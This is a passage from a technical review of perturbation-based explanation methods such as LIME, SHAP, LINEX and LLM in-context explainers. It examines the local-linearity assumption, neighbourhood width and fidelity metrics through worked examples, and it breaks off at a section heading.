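# Local linearity in perturbation-based explanations with large language models: the assumption, the choice of neighbourhood, and the fidelity of feature rankings

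## What it means for a model to be linear near an input

Perturbation-based explanation is a family of techniques for finding out which parts of an input mattered most to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An analyst makes slightly changed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and infers from the changes in output which features the model relied on. Because the procedure needs only the model's inputs and outputs, it works equally on a credit-scoring formula, an image classifier or a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network trained to predict text that underlies chatbots. The usual result is a feature ranking, which lists the input features in order of importance for that prediction.

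Such lists can have legal weight. US law requires a creditor who refuses an applicant to give the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to draw those reasons from explanation algorithms. The reasons then have to match what the model did. Researchers call this match "fidelity" or "faithfulness", mostly interchangeably.

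The methods turn the model's outputs into a feature ranking by assuming that the model is simple close to the input. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed that eight popular methods with different motivations all fit a linear model, a weighted sum of the features, to the model's behaviour around one input. The methods differ in how they define the neighbourhood around the input and how they measure the linear model's error.

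### A model, a perturbation and a neighbourhood

Here f is the model whose prediction needs explaining. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) give an example with a table row of four numbers, x = (0.114, 0.111, 0.004, 0), which f assigns to class 1. They add a random change δ = (0.316, −0.112, −0.200, −0.139) and get the perturbation x′ = (0.430, −0.001, −0.196, −0.139), which f assigns to class 0.

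The perturbation δ flipped the prediction, but it changed all four features at once, so we cannot tell from this pair alone which one was responsible. More pairs help, and they are drawn from a distribution called the neighbourhood of x, which here is a normal distribution centred on x with variance σ². The linearity assumption makes a few samples enough. If f really were a weighted sum plus a constant, and returned numbers rather than classes, five perturbations in general position would determine all four weights and the constant exactly. When f is not a weighted sum, there are no exact weights to find, however many perturbations are used.

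### The Taylor argument

The justification for the assumption is a piece of calculus. For a smooth f and a change δ,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + b₁δ₁ + … + b_dδ_d + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms.

Each bᵢ is the slope of f in the direction of feature i at x, and together they form the gradient. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how fast the slopes change. If the curvature is at most M throughout the neighbourhood, the error of the linear part is at most ½M‖δ‖². Halving the step δ halves the linear part but reduces the error bound to a quarter, so every smooth function is approximately linear close enough to x.

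How close to x is close enough depends on M, which someone who sees only outputs does not know. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that f could be, measured by how well the set can fit random labels. If all one knows is that f is differentiable and bounded, the gradient at x is not informative. The proof alters any candidate function in a tiny region around x so that its gradient at x matches that of f, without changing its values at the sample points. The same construction works even for functions that stay within a very small distance of a linear function. Gradients become informative once there are known bounds on the functions' slopes and curvature.

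The gradient of a decision tree doesn't show which features the tree uses, because the tree's output is a set of flat steps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A linear fit over perturbations of some width can average across small fluctuations and steps, which a gradient at a point cannot. But a wider neighbourhood also includes more curvature.

A ranking by coefficient size orders the features by |bᵢ|, which is how much the output changes per unit change in feature i with the others held fixed. Recording age in months instead of years divides its coefficient by 12 without changing the model's predictions, so the ranking makes sense only when the features are on comparable scales.

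They are also local. Take f = x₁² + x₂² − 1, whose slopes are 2x₁ and 2x₂. At the point (0.6, 0.8) the gradient is (1.2, 1.6) and x₂ leads. At (0.8, 0.6) it is (1.6, 1.2) and x₁ leads. Both points give the same output, zero, and neither ranking is wrong. The linear part at (0.6, 0.8) predicts small steps well and large ones badly:

| Step from (0.6, 0.8) | True change in f | Change the gradient predicts |
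|---|---|---|
| x₁ up by 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| x₂ up by 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| x₁ up by 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| x₁ down by 1.2 | 0 | −1.44 |

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least the distance between f and the best linear model over the whole input space. If f is linear, that distance is zero and the bound is trivial. Otherwise, "the best explanation of this prediction" is undefined until the neighbourhood is specified.

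### A flat boundary and a linear output

Papers in this field conflate two assumptions about f. The first is that the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another, is flat near x. The second is that the output itself, a score or probability, is a weighted sum plus a constant near x. Kroeger and colleagues, for example, say their approach builds on "local linear approximations" but then state the assumption as "a simple linear decision boundary".

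Assuming a linear output is stronger than assuming a flat boundary. If the output is a weighted sum throughout the neighbourhood and the boundary passes through it, the boundary there must be flat. But a flat boundary does not imply a linear output, and logistic regression is the standard example. It computes a weighted sum b·x + c and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p. The boundary at p = 0.5 is a plane, but the probability is only approximately linear, since its slope in feature i is p(1 − p)bᵢ. That slope is a quarter of the coefficient at the boundary and less than a twentieth of it where p = 0.95. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so the feature ranking stays the same as the slopes change. For f = x₁² + x₂² − 1, neither assumption holds exactly, because the output is quadratic and the boundary is a circle.

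The assumption an explanation needs depends on whether f returns a score or a label. Günther and colleagues distinguish the score f(x) from the label, which is the sign of the score. Labels jump from one value to the other, so they are far from linear. If the boundary is flat, a linear fit to the labels can still rank the features correctly. With enough samples and normal noise of equal width on every feature, its coefficients are proportional to those of the plane. The perturbations must fall on both sides of the boundary, because if they all stay in one class, the labels are constant and give no basis for a ranking. The probabilities may still show a clear slope in that case.

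### Three places for a language model

The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports Singh and colleagues' distinction between interpreting an LLM and using one to produce explanations. Perturbation methods add a third role, in which an LLM writes the changed copies of a text. The linearity assumption applies to a different object in each role.

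When the LLM is the explainer, it reads a list of perturbations with the explained model's outputs and names the important features. The local linearity assumption applies to the explained model, which may be a logistic regression or a small neural network, not to the LLM. The method also assumes that an LLM can estimate slopes from a list of numbers, which is an empirical question.

When the LLM is the model being explained, the assumption concerns the LLM's own output. Sometimes the features are numbers in a prompt, and the Taylor argument carries over, at least in outline. More often they are words or passages, each either present (1) or removed (0). Linearity then means that removing a given word shifts the output by a fixed amount, no matter which other words remain. The Taylor argument doesn't apply here because the smallest possible step is removing one whole word, so staying close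 to the input can only mean removing few words at a time.

Suppose a hypothetical sentiment model gives "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive, "bad" 0.1, "not" 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. If the effects of removing each word added up, "not bad" would score 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0. The gap of 0.7 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one word depends on the presence of the other. Because the text has only two words, no smaller neighbourhood would exclude this interaction.

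When an LLM writes the perturbations, the model being explained is usually a separate classifier. That classifier has to be roughly linear over the sentences the LLM produces, since those sentences form the neighbourhood. A fluent rewrite may change more about a sentence than the one word under test.

### Coefficient, contribution and SHAP

Even an exactly linear model has no single correct feature ranking. Suppose f = 4x₁ + x₂, both features average zero in the data, and a case is at (0.5, 3). x₁ ranks first by coefficient (4 against 1), but x₂ ranks first by contribution, which is coefficient times value (3 against 2). Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the output four times as much as raising x₂ by 0.1, but returning x₂ to its average lowers the output more than returning x₁ to its average. Someone deciding what to change therefore needs the coefficients, while someone explaining the present score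 needs the contributions. The adverse-credit procedure that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, which a US bank proposed, is contribution-based.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known method of the contribution type. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the average output of f when the features in a set S keep their values from x and the remaining features vary as they do in the data. The SHAP value of feature j is the change from v(S) to v(S with j added), averaged over all sets S that lack j:

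Φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ).

SHAP values add up to f(x) minus the average output, a property called efficiency. The usual version draws the remaining features independently of the fixed ones. In that version, if the model is linear, adding feature j changes v by bⱼ times (xⱼ minus its average) whatever else is in S, so that product is the feature's SHAP value. If the features have averages of zero, the SHAP value is bⱼxⱼ.

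Whether a method recovers the coefficients or the contributions depends on how it perturbs the input. Han and colleagues show that for a linear f, methods that add noise to the features return the coefficients, while methods that multiply the features by zeros and ones, or scale them down towards zero, return the contributions as they are usually set up. They checked this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of World Health Organization data, explaining 100 test cases with each method, and the results matched the derivation. LIME, which fits a weighted linear model to perturbed inputs, returned the contributions because they ran it with zeros and ones, though a version that adds noise also exists. For words, the contribution and the coefficient are equal because a word that is present has the value 1.

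Practitioners seem to be aware of the mismatch. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 of them thought that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME reports coefficients and SHAP reports Shapley values. These data scientists compared the rankings instead. Comparing rankings helps less than one would hope, as the two-feature example shows.

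### Measures of fidelity

Two measures in wide use came out of those interviews. Of the 25 data scientists, 21 said the set of top features was the most critical piece of information they took from an explanation, and 18 also looked closely at the order. Krishna and colleagues accordingly defined feature agreement (FA) and rank agreement (RA) between two explanations, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the same pair:

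FA = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

RA = (number of features in both top-k lists at the same position) / k

If one list is A, B, C and the other is B, A, C, then at k = 3 feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is one third. Both measures ignore the sign of a feature's effect.

Agreement between two explanations says nothing about whether either is right. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanation methods, made the measures into tests of fidelity by replacing one of the two lists with a reference: the coefficients of a logistic regression, which anyone can read off. For models without readable coefficients they use the prediction gap, which comes in two forms, one for important features (PGI) and one for unimportant ones (PGU):

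PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, with noise added to the top k features only

PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, with noise added to all the other features

A good ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU. For text, Kroeger and colleagues remove words instead of adding noise. Published scores usually combine several values of k by taking the area under a curve.

On a logistic regression trained on home-equity loan applications, Agarwal and colleagues found perfect feature agreement for plain gradients, 0.910 for LIME and only 0.195 for SHAP, against 0.149 for random rankings. In rank agreement, SHAP scored 0.029, below the 0.046 for random rankings. These scores don't show that SHAP misdescribes the model, because the reference ranking uses the model's coefficients, whereas SHAP estimates feature contributions. A flawless SHAP ranking can therefore score badly. SHAP's prediction gap (PGI) of 0.045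 was also close to random (0.039) and far from the gradients' 0.076. But PGI isn't an independent check, because equal noise on every feature moves a weighted sum most where the coefficients are largest, so it also favours rankings by coefficient size. For the same reasons, an LLM that outscores SHAP on these measures doesn't necessarily describe the model better.

More generally, rankings do well under the perturbations they were made for. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) builds rankings for tree models by optimising directly for a squared version of PGI. These rankings almost always beat SHAP's on that measure, even when the noise used for scoring was wider or narrower than the noise used to build them. Han and colleagues perturbed the features each method ranked lowest, setting them to zero in one test and adding noise in another. On the same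 neural network, the contribution-type methods did best under zeroing and the gradient methods did best under noise.

R² measures something else, the fit of a linear surrogate g, meaning the linear model that a method such as LIME fits to the outputs of f:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x′) − g(x′))² / Σ (f(x′) − f̄)²

The sums run over the perturbations, with weights if the method uses them, and f̄ is the mean output. A value of 1 means that g reproduces f exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. R² measures how well a linear function fits the output, and it can fall a long way while the feature ranking stays right. For f = x₁² + x₂² − 1 at (0.6, 0.8), with normal noise of width σ on both features, the best linear fit has slopes 1.2 and 1.6 at every σ, but its R² is 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.99 at σ = 0.1 and 0.5 at σ = 1. A linear fit to the labels of a classifier with a flat boundary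 through x reaches an R² of only about 0.64. R² can also be misleadingly high, because a surrogate with nearly as many coefficients as data points will fit almost anything. Han and colleagues remark that, to their knowledge, implementations of LIME do not hold back any perturbations for testing.

Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that Shanklin and colleagues restate, tests the Taylor argument more directly. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. If the explanation is the gradient, infidelity equals the squared error of the linear approximation, averaged over the neighbourhood.

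Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and two measures for text can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of the text measures deletes the words an explanation selects and the other keeps only those words, so they are the text versions of PGI and PGU, up to the sign of the change. These two measures can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a review contains "excellent" and "superb", either of which is enough for a confident positive prediction, and an explanation names "excellent" as the top word. Deleting "excellent" doesn't change the prediction, because "superb" is still there, so PGI is zero, the worst possible score. Deleting everything except "excellent" doesn't change the prediction either, so PGU is zero, the best possible score. If the effects of words added up, both gaps could be zero only if the review as a whole had no effect on the output.

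## LIME: fitting a weighted linear model to perturbed inputs

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is probably the best-known explanation method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of f at an input x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

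The sum runs over the perturbations z. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from x, so errors close to x count more than errors far away. Ω(g) penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite when g has more than K non-zero coefficients, which limits the explanation to at most K features.

### The procedure for a row of numbers

Take a table row with d numerical features, all scaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. In its plainest form, LIME ranks the features in five steps:

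1. Draw N perturbations. As Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, point out, LIME draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, wherever x happens to lie.
2. Run f on each perturbation and record the output, usually the probability of one class.
3. Give each perturbation the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D is its distance from x and ν is the kernel width. (Ribeiro and colleagues leave out the 2, which only rescales ν.)
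4. Select K features with Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. A heavy penalty holds every coefficient at zero, and features enter one by one as the penalty falls.
5. Fit the coefficients of those K features by weighted least squares, and sort them by size.

For text, LIME instead perturbs the input by deleting words. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while an image network took about ten minutes. The time needed depends on N and on the speed of f, so a slow model limits the number of perturbations.

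Minimising the objective over ν would not give a useful width, because a smaller ν shrinks every weight, and therefore the loss, whatever g is. The software sets a default instead. In the Python package the default is 0.75√d, according to *lime tabular*, a copy of the source code. The R version uses √d, according to the book chapter *LIME and Neighborhood*, so its default is a third wider for the same data.

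### The width decides the ranking

A small example shows how much the explanation depends on the kernel width. Suppose we want to explain the prediction of f = x₁ + 5x₂³ at the origin. To keep the algebra short, we add independent normal noise with standard deviation s to both features and fit an unweighted linear model. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study this version, which they call C-LIME, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. It needs no kernel because the perturbations already cluster around the input x, so s replaces the kernel width.

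They prove that, with many perturbations, the slope for feature i is the covariance of f with that feature, divided by s². The average of x₂⁴ under normal noise is 3s⁴, so

b₁ = cov(x₁ + 5x₂³, x₁) / s² = s² / s² = 1

b₂ = cov(x₁ + 5x₂³, x₂) / s² = 5 · 3s⁴ / s² = 15s².

By their theorem, each slope also equals the average gradient over the neighbourhood, which provides a check. The derivative of 5x₂³ is 15x₂², and its average is 15s².

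| s | Slope of x₁ | Slope of x₂ | Top feature | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | x₁ | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | x₁ | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.35 | x₂ | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.75 | x₂ | 0.62 |

The order flips at s ≈ 0.26, where 15s² = 1. Sampling error does not cause the flip, since the slopes are the exact best fits. The surrogate describes the effect of small changes at s = 0.1, for which x₂ barely matters, and of larger changes at s = 0.5, for which the cubic term dominates.

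In the row for s = 0.3, x₂ has the larger slope, even though a step of 0.3 in x₂ changes f by only 0.135 and the same step in x₁ changes it by 0.3. The covariance for x₂ depends on the fourth power of the noise, so a few perturbations with a large x₂ dominate the fit. The prediction gap (PGI) is less sensitive to them because it averages absolute changes. It is 0.80s for noise on x₁ alone and 7.98s³ for noise on x₂ alone, and these are equal at s ≈ 0.32. Between s = 0.26 and s = 0.32, the surrogate therefore ranks x₂ first and PGI ranks x₁ first under the same noise.

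Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if f is highly non-linear even close to x, and they suggest estimating the fit on the perturbations and showing it to the user. Here, R² is 0.75 at the flip, so a user would see that the surrogate misses something, but not that the top two features are tied or that a slightly different width would swap them.

### Curvature against noise

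If the target is the gradient at x, curvature biases the fitted slope of x₂ by 15s², and narrowing the neighbourhood reduces this bias. Noise in f limits how far the neighbourhood can be narrowed. An interface may round probabilities to two decimals, a tree ensemble's output changes in small steps, and a model that samples its answers can return a different output each time.

Suppose each output carries an independent error of standard deviation τ. With n perturbations, each fitted slope then has a standard error of about τ/(s√n), because the same error in the output matters more when the inputs are closer together. Take τ = 0.05 and n = 100:

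- At s = 0.1 the standard error is 0.05, and the ranking is safe.
- At s = 0.01 it is 0.5. The true slopes are 1 and nearly 0, but about one run in seven puts x₂ first.

The mean squared error of the slope of x₂ is its squared bias plus its variance, (15s²)² + τ²/(ns²), which is smallest at s ≈ 0.06 in this example. The best width is inversely proportional to the sixth root of n, so halving it takes 64 times as many perturbations. Like the Taylor bound, this calculation requires the curvature of f.

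Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues give a general bound on how many perturbations C-LIME needs before its slopes stabilise, and the bound grows without limit as the neighbourhood width s approaches zero. In their experiments, though, the slopes stabilised faster at smaller widths. Based on the arithmetic above, I think these results are compatible, because the bound covers every function with outputs between −1 and 1, including discontinuous ones, while for a smooth function without noise a narrower neighbourhood leaves less curvature to average out.

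LIME itself also wastes samples, because it draws perturbations widely and then discounts the distant ones. With a narrow kernel, nearly all of the N perturbations get almost no weight. *GLIME* (2023) proves a sufficient sample size for LIME on binary features that contains the factor e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that factor by about 160,000. LIME may need far fewer samples in practice, but drawing the perturbations near x avoids the waste.

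### Where the default neighbourhood lies

LIME's default settings tend to make the neighbourhood too wide. Multiplying a normal sampling distribution by a normal-shaped kernel gives another normal distribution, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derive its centre and spread in *Explaining the Explainer*. For standardised features, the centre is x/(1 + ν²) and the standard deviation is ν/√(1 + ν²). With two features and the default ν = 0.75√d, the centre lies 47% of the way from the data mean to x, and the spread is 73% of the data's. With 20 features, the figures are 8% and 96%, so the local surrogate is close to a global one.

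Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest on a two-feature dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents, then plotted LIME's linear boundary for three inputs in different places. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three inputs. LIME's lines reflected the features that matter across the whole dataset and obscured the ones that matter locally.

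By default the package also replaces each numerical feature with a yes-or-no feature that records whether the perturbation falls in the same quartile of the data as x. A coefficient then reflects the difference between perturbations inside that quartile and those outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed this version for linear f and found that each coefficient is the slope of f for that feature times a multiplier that differs between features. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight unused features and ν = 1, LIME returned about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. It picked out the right features but ranked x₁ well above x₂, although their slopes were equal in size. At ν = 0.53 the coefficient of x₂ was zero.

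For a linear f, the coefficient is zero when the weighted perturbations centre on the middle of the feature's quartile, because perturbations inside and outside the quartile then have the same average value and so the same average output. For a feature with the value 0.43 and a quartile from 0 to 0.67, this happens at ν = 0.53, where the centre is 0.43/(1 + 0.53²) ≈ 0.34. In this example, a narrower kernel moves the centre above the middle, so most of the weight outside the quartile falls on higher values and the coefficient takes the opposite sign to the slope. Very narrow kernels fail for a different reason, which is that all perturbations with non-negligible weight lie in x's own quartile, leaving none outside it for comparison.

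Garreau and von Luxburg measured distance between the numerical feature values, whereas the package measures it between the yes-or-no features. With the package's default width, a perturbation that falls outside x's quartile on every feature keeps 41% of the full weight, for any d. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) covers the default implementation and derives explicit coefficients in the limit of many perturbations. Such formulas let a user predict the effect of a given ν, but they don't provide a rule for choosing it, and Garreau and von Luxburg describe finding a well-founded rule as an open problem.

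### Centring on the nearest boundary

Laugel and colleagues move the centre of the neighbourhood away from x. Their method, Local Surrogate, searches outward from x in growing spheres until it finds an input that f assigns to another class. It then draws perturbations uniformly from a ball around that input and fits the surrogate to f's labels. The perturbations are therefore likely to include both classes, which sampling around x cannot guarantee. The method requires the decision boundary to be flat inside the ball, but f's output need not be linear there.

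They compared it with LIME at the default width and with LIME at a width tuned for each dataset, explaining random forests on four public datasets. The score is the AUC of the surrogate against the forest's labels in a small ball around x, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
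| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width helped little, which supports the authors' case for moving the centre. However, the test favours Local Surrogate because it scores agreement on classes, and Local Surrogate trains on classes while LIME trains on probabilities. AUC is also undefined in a ball that contains only one class, and the authors acknowledge that too small a radius can miss the boundary.

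Moving the centre of the neighbourhood can change the ranking as much as changing its width does. Suppose a classifier accepts an applicant when x₁ + 5x₂³ exceeds 1, and the applicant is at the origin. The gradient there is (1, 0), so x₁ ranks first. The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.12, 0.56), where the gradient is (1, 4.7), so x₂ ranks first. The ranking at the boundary is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would reverse the decision, while someone asking how the present score responds to small changes needs the ranking at the origin. The user still has to set the radius of the neighbourhood, and the scaling of the features determines which boundary point is nearest.

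### Choosing a neighbourhood before a method

Han and colleagues unify eight methods, some of which differ in only one choice. LIME and KernelSHAP, a procedure for estimating SHAP values, differ only in how they weight perturbations made of zeros and ones. C-LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, use the same neighbourhood but measure the surrogate's error differently.

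Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by whether it can return f when f is itself linear. For continuous features, this test favours adding noise over switching features on and off. Switching can also miss a feature's effect. If f = sin(wx) and wx equals π at the input, keeping the feature gives sin π = 0 and removing it gives sin 0 = 0, so the feature appears to have no effect. They also object to fitting a surrogate on binary features to a model that takes continuous inputs, as LIME does, because the two functions do not share an input space.

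The test cannot determine which width to use, because C-LIME recovers a linear f correctly at every s. It passes at both s = 0.1 and s = 0.5, even though those widths give conflicting explanations of x₁ + 5x₂³. Han and colleagues leave the choice to the user's context. Testing the surrogate on held-back perturbations cannot determine the width either, since they come from the same neighbourhood as the perturbations used to fit it.

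*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) questions whether a single right level of locality exists. It proposes varying the level interactively and reporting coverage, which is roughly how far a surrogate's description extends. For the cubic example, that would mean telling the user that x₁ ranks first below s = 0.26 and x₂ ranks first above it. This requires a few more fits but is more informative than either ranking alone.

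### Agreement across neighbourhoods

Stability is another possible criterion. In *Locally Invariant Explanations* (NeurIPS 2023), Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues build it into the fitting procedure. They want explanations to give consistent practical advice, since it makes little sense to tell one loan applicant to raise their salary and a nearly identical applicant to lower it.

LINEX creates several neighbourhoods of the same input and gives each a linear model. The explanation is the sum of these models. LINEX adjusts each model's coefficients in turn so that the sum fits that model's neighbourhood, and stops when no model can be adjusted to improve the fit. Every coefficient must stay between −γ and γ. A separate limit on the absolute size of the summed coefficients keeps the explanation short.

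Suppose there is one feature, two neighbourhoods and γ = 5. If the best slopes are 2 and −1, the first model's coefficient rises to 5 and the second's falls to −5, so they sum to 0. If the best slopes are 2 and 1, the first coefficient again reaches 5, but the second settles at −4, so they sum to 1. LINEX therefore drops a feature when its best slopes have opposite signs, and otherwise uses the slope closer to zero. An ordinary fit to the pooled perturbations would return roughly an average of the slopes.

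Dhurandhar and colleagues report that LINEX explanations are much more stable than LIME's, with similar fidelity. Part of this stability comes from the procedure rather than from f, because LINEX tends to remove features whose effect reverses near x, even when the model depends heavily on them. Removing them is sensible when the explanation is meant as advice, but less so when it is meant to describe the model.

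LINEX's feature ranking also depends on how the neighbourhoods differ. In the simplest version, LINEX draws one set of noisy copies and resamples it with replacement, so all the neighbourhoods have the same width. At s = 0.5, every resample of the cubic example would give x₂ a slope near 3.75 and rank it first. If one neighbourhood had width 0.1 and another 0.5, the cautious rule would give x₂ a slope of 0.15, and x₁ would rank first. The user still chooses the width and number of neighbourhoods, γ, and the limit on the sum.

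### Matching the model at the input

A LIME surrogate need not reproduce the prediction it explains. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, with quartile features, the surrogate's value g(x) generally differs from the model's prediction f(x), even when f is linear and the number of perturbations is unlimited. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, prevent this by requiring w·x = f(x), where w holds the surrogate's weights and at most k of them are non-zero. They first convert every feature to −1 or +1. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. A low debt ratio, which the applicant has (+1), has weight −0.03, and a long credit history, which the applicant lacks (−1), has weight −0.11. The two features contribute −3 and +11 percentage points, which add up to 8.

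Their neighbourhood gives a perturbation that differs from x on m features a probability proportional to e^(−λm). At λ = 0 all combinations are equally likely, and a larger λ keeps perturbations closer to x. Within it they define two errors, both averages of squared differences divided by four:

- The fidelity error compares w·z with f(z) over all perturbations z.
- The relevance error compares f(z) with f(x), but only over perturbations with w·z = w·x, for which the explanation predicts no change.

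The relevance error is closer to what a user wants to know, but minimising it is intractable for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues prove that it is at most (1 + e^(−λ))^k times the fidelity error, which is easy to estimate from samples. Wherever w·z = w·x, the surrogate's prediction equals f(x), so the two errors coincide. This holds for all perturbations that leave the k selected features unchanged, which together have probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ))^k. Dividing the fidelity error by that probability gives the bound. With k = 5, the factor is 32 at λ = 0, about 4.8 at λ = 1 and 1.9 at λ = 2.

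In their experiments, LIME kept to the limit on features but did not match f at the input, and this extra freedom sometimes gave it the lower fidelity error. Both of their algorithms had lower relevance error than LIME across different values of k, λ and the number of samples. One finds a provably optimal fit on small and medium problems, and the other is a faster approximation. Because the framework was built to optimize relevance, this result shows that the algorithms achieve their objective, not that LIME fails at its own.

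Because the surrogate must match the model exactly and has no constant term, it would have to give some features non-zero weights even if the model charged everyone 8%. The bound tightens as the neighbourhood shrinks, but this does not determine how large a neighbourhood the user cares about. Koriche and colleagues leave the user to choose λ, k and the thresholds that turn numbers into −1 and +1.

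## In-Context Explainers: asking an LLM to rank features from sixteen perturbations

LIME uses least squares to turn perturbations into a feature ranking. Kroeger and colleagues instead put the perturbations in a prompt and ask an LLM which features matter most. They rely on in-context learning, an LLM's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without retraining. The first version of their paper, from October 2023, was titled *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* and included four prompting strategies. The 2024 revision has three, called Perturb ICL, Perturb+Guide ICL and Explain ICL.

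The first two use perturbations and assume that f's decision boundary is flat near the input x, however complicated it is elsewhere. Kroeger and colleagues expect that an LLM given enough perturbations can approximate f well enough to name its top features. They hope to need fewer samples than LIME and to get explanations in ordinary language.

### From one input to sixteen examples

The procedure for one table row has six steps:

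1. Draw 10,000 perturbations by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every feature of x.
2. Run f on each one and record the predicted class and its probability.
3. Keep the sixteen perturbations on which f is most confident.
4. Write each as a line of text, with the features renamed A, B, C and so on, followed by the class or the change in class.
5. Add some context, a question and instructions, and send the prompt to the LLM at temperature 0, the setting that makes its replies vary least.
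6. Read the ranking from the last line of the reply with a script.

Kroeger and colleagues chose the noise width and the number of draws to get equal numbers from each class "whenever possible". They do not explain how step 3 preserves that balance. Taking the sixteen most confident draws overall would usually upset it, because if x is in class 1, the most confident draws are those that move it deeper into class 1. Yet in one prompt they print, six of the eleven examples shown have one outcome and five the other, so they presumably selected within each class. The calculations below assume eight draws from each class when both have enough draws.

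Showing the LLM only sixteen perturbations keeps the prompt short but does not limit how many times f has to run. Each explanation still takes 10,000 runs of f, twice as many as Ribeiro and colleagues used for LIME. *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer* (2025), which applies the same idea to models that detect duplicated code, attributes the need for a short prompt to the limit on prompt length and the drop in LLM performance when a prompt holds too much information.

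The same noise width applies to every feature, including any that can only be 0 or 1. In the example from Recidivism, a dataset with six features, x ends in 0, 0, 1, and the perturbation ends in −0.139, 0.050, 0.987. If those three are yes-or-no features, no real case has such values. A change from 0 to 1 is also ten standard deviations of the noise, so the prompt contains almost no evidence about its effect unless f is linear over that distance.

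### The data formats and the instructions

Kroeger and colleagues write each example in one of two formats. Here is the same Recidivism perturbation in both:

| Format | A | B | C | D | E | F | Output entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed sample x′ | 0.430 | −0.001 | −0.196 | −0.139 | 0.050 | 0.987 | Output: 0 |
| Change δ | 0.316 | −0.112 | −0.200 | −0.139 | 0.050 | −0.013 | Change in output: 1 |

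The change format is the default. With it, the LLM does not have to subtract x from each example, and Kroeger and colleagues found that it gave better rankings. Since x is in class 1 and x′ is in class 0, the change should strictly be −1, but reversing the sign of every change does not affect the order of importance.

In the change format, the printed prompts omit x itself, so the LLM cannot compute contributions and can at most rank features by coefficient size. The prompts also omit the probabilities. When f's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the example records no change, whereas LIME would fit its surrogate to that drop.

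A Perturb ICL prompt has four parts. The context describes a two-class model and lists its features, and the dataset contains the sixteen examples. The question asks for the most important features (five in the Recidivism template). The instructions begin with "Think about the question" and ask for the reasoning first, then a ranked list alone on the last line.

Perturb+Guide ICL changes only the instructions. The LLM is to go through the features in order, rate the importance of each from 0 to 100, and give negative correlations as much weight as positive ones. After each rating, it is to insert the feature into a running ranking, so after feature B the ranking is AB or BA. Kroeger and colleagues added the running ranking to prevent ties.

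### How often the noise crosses the boundary

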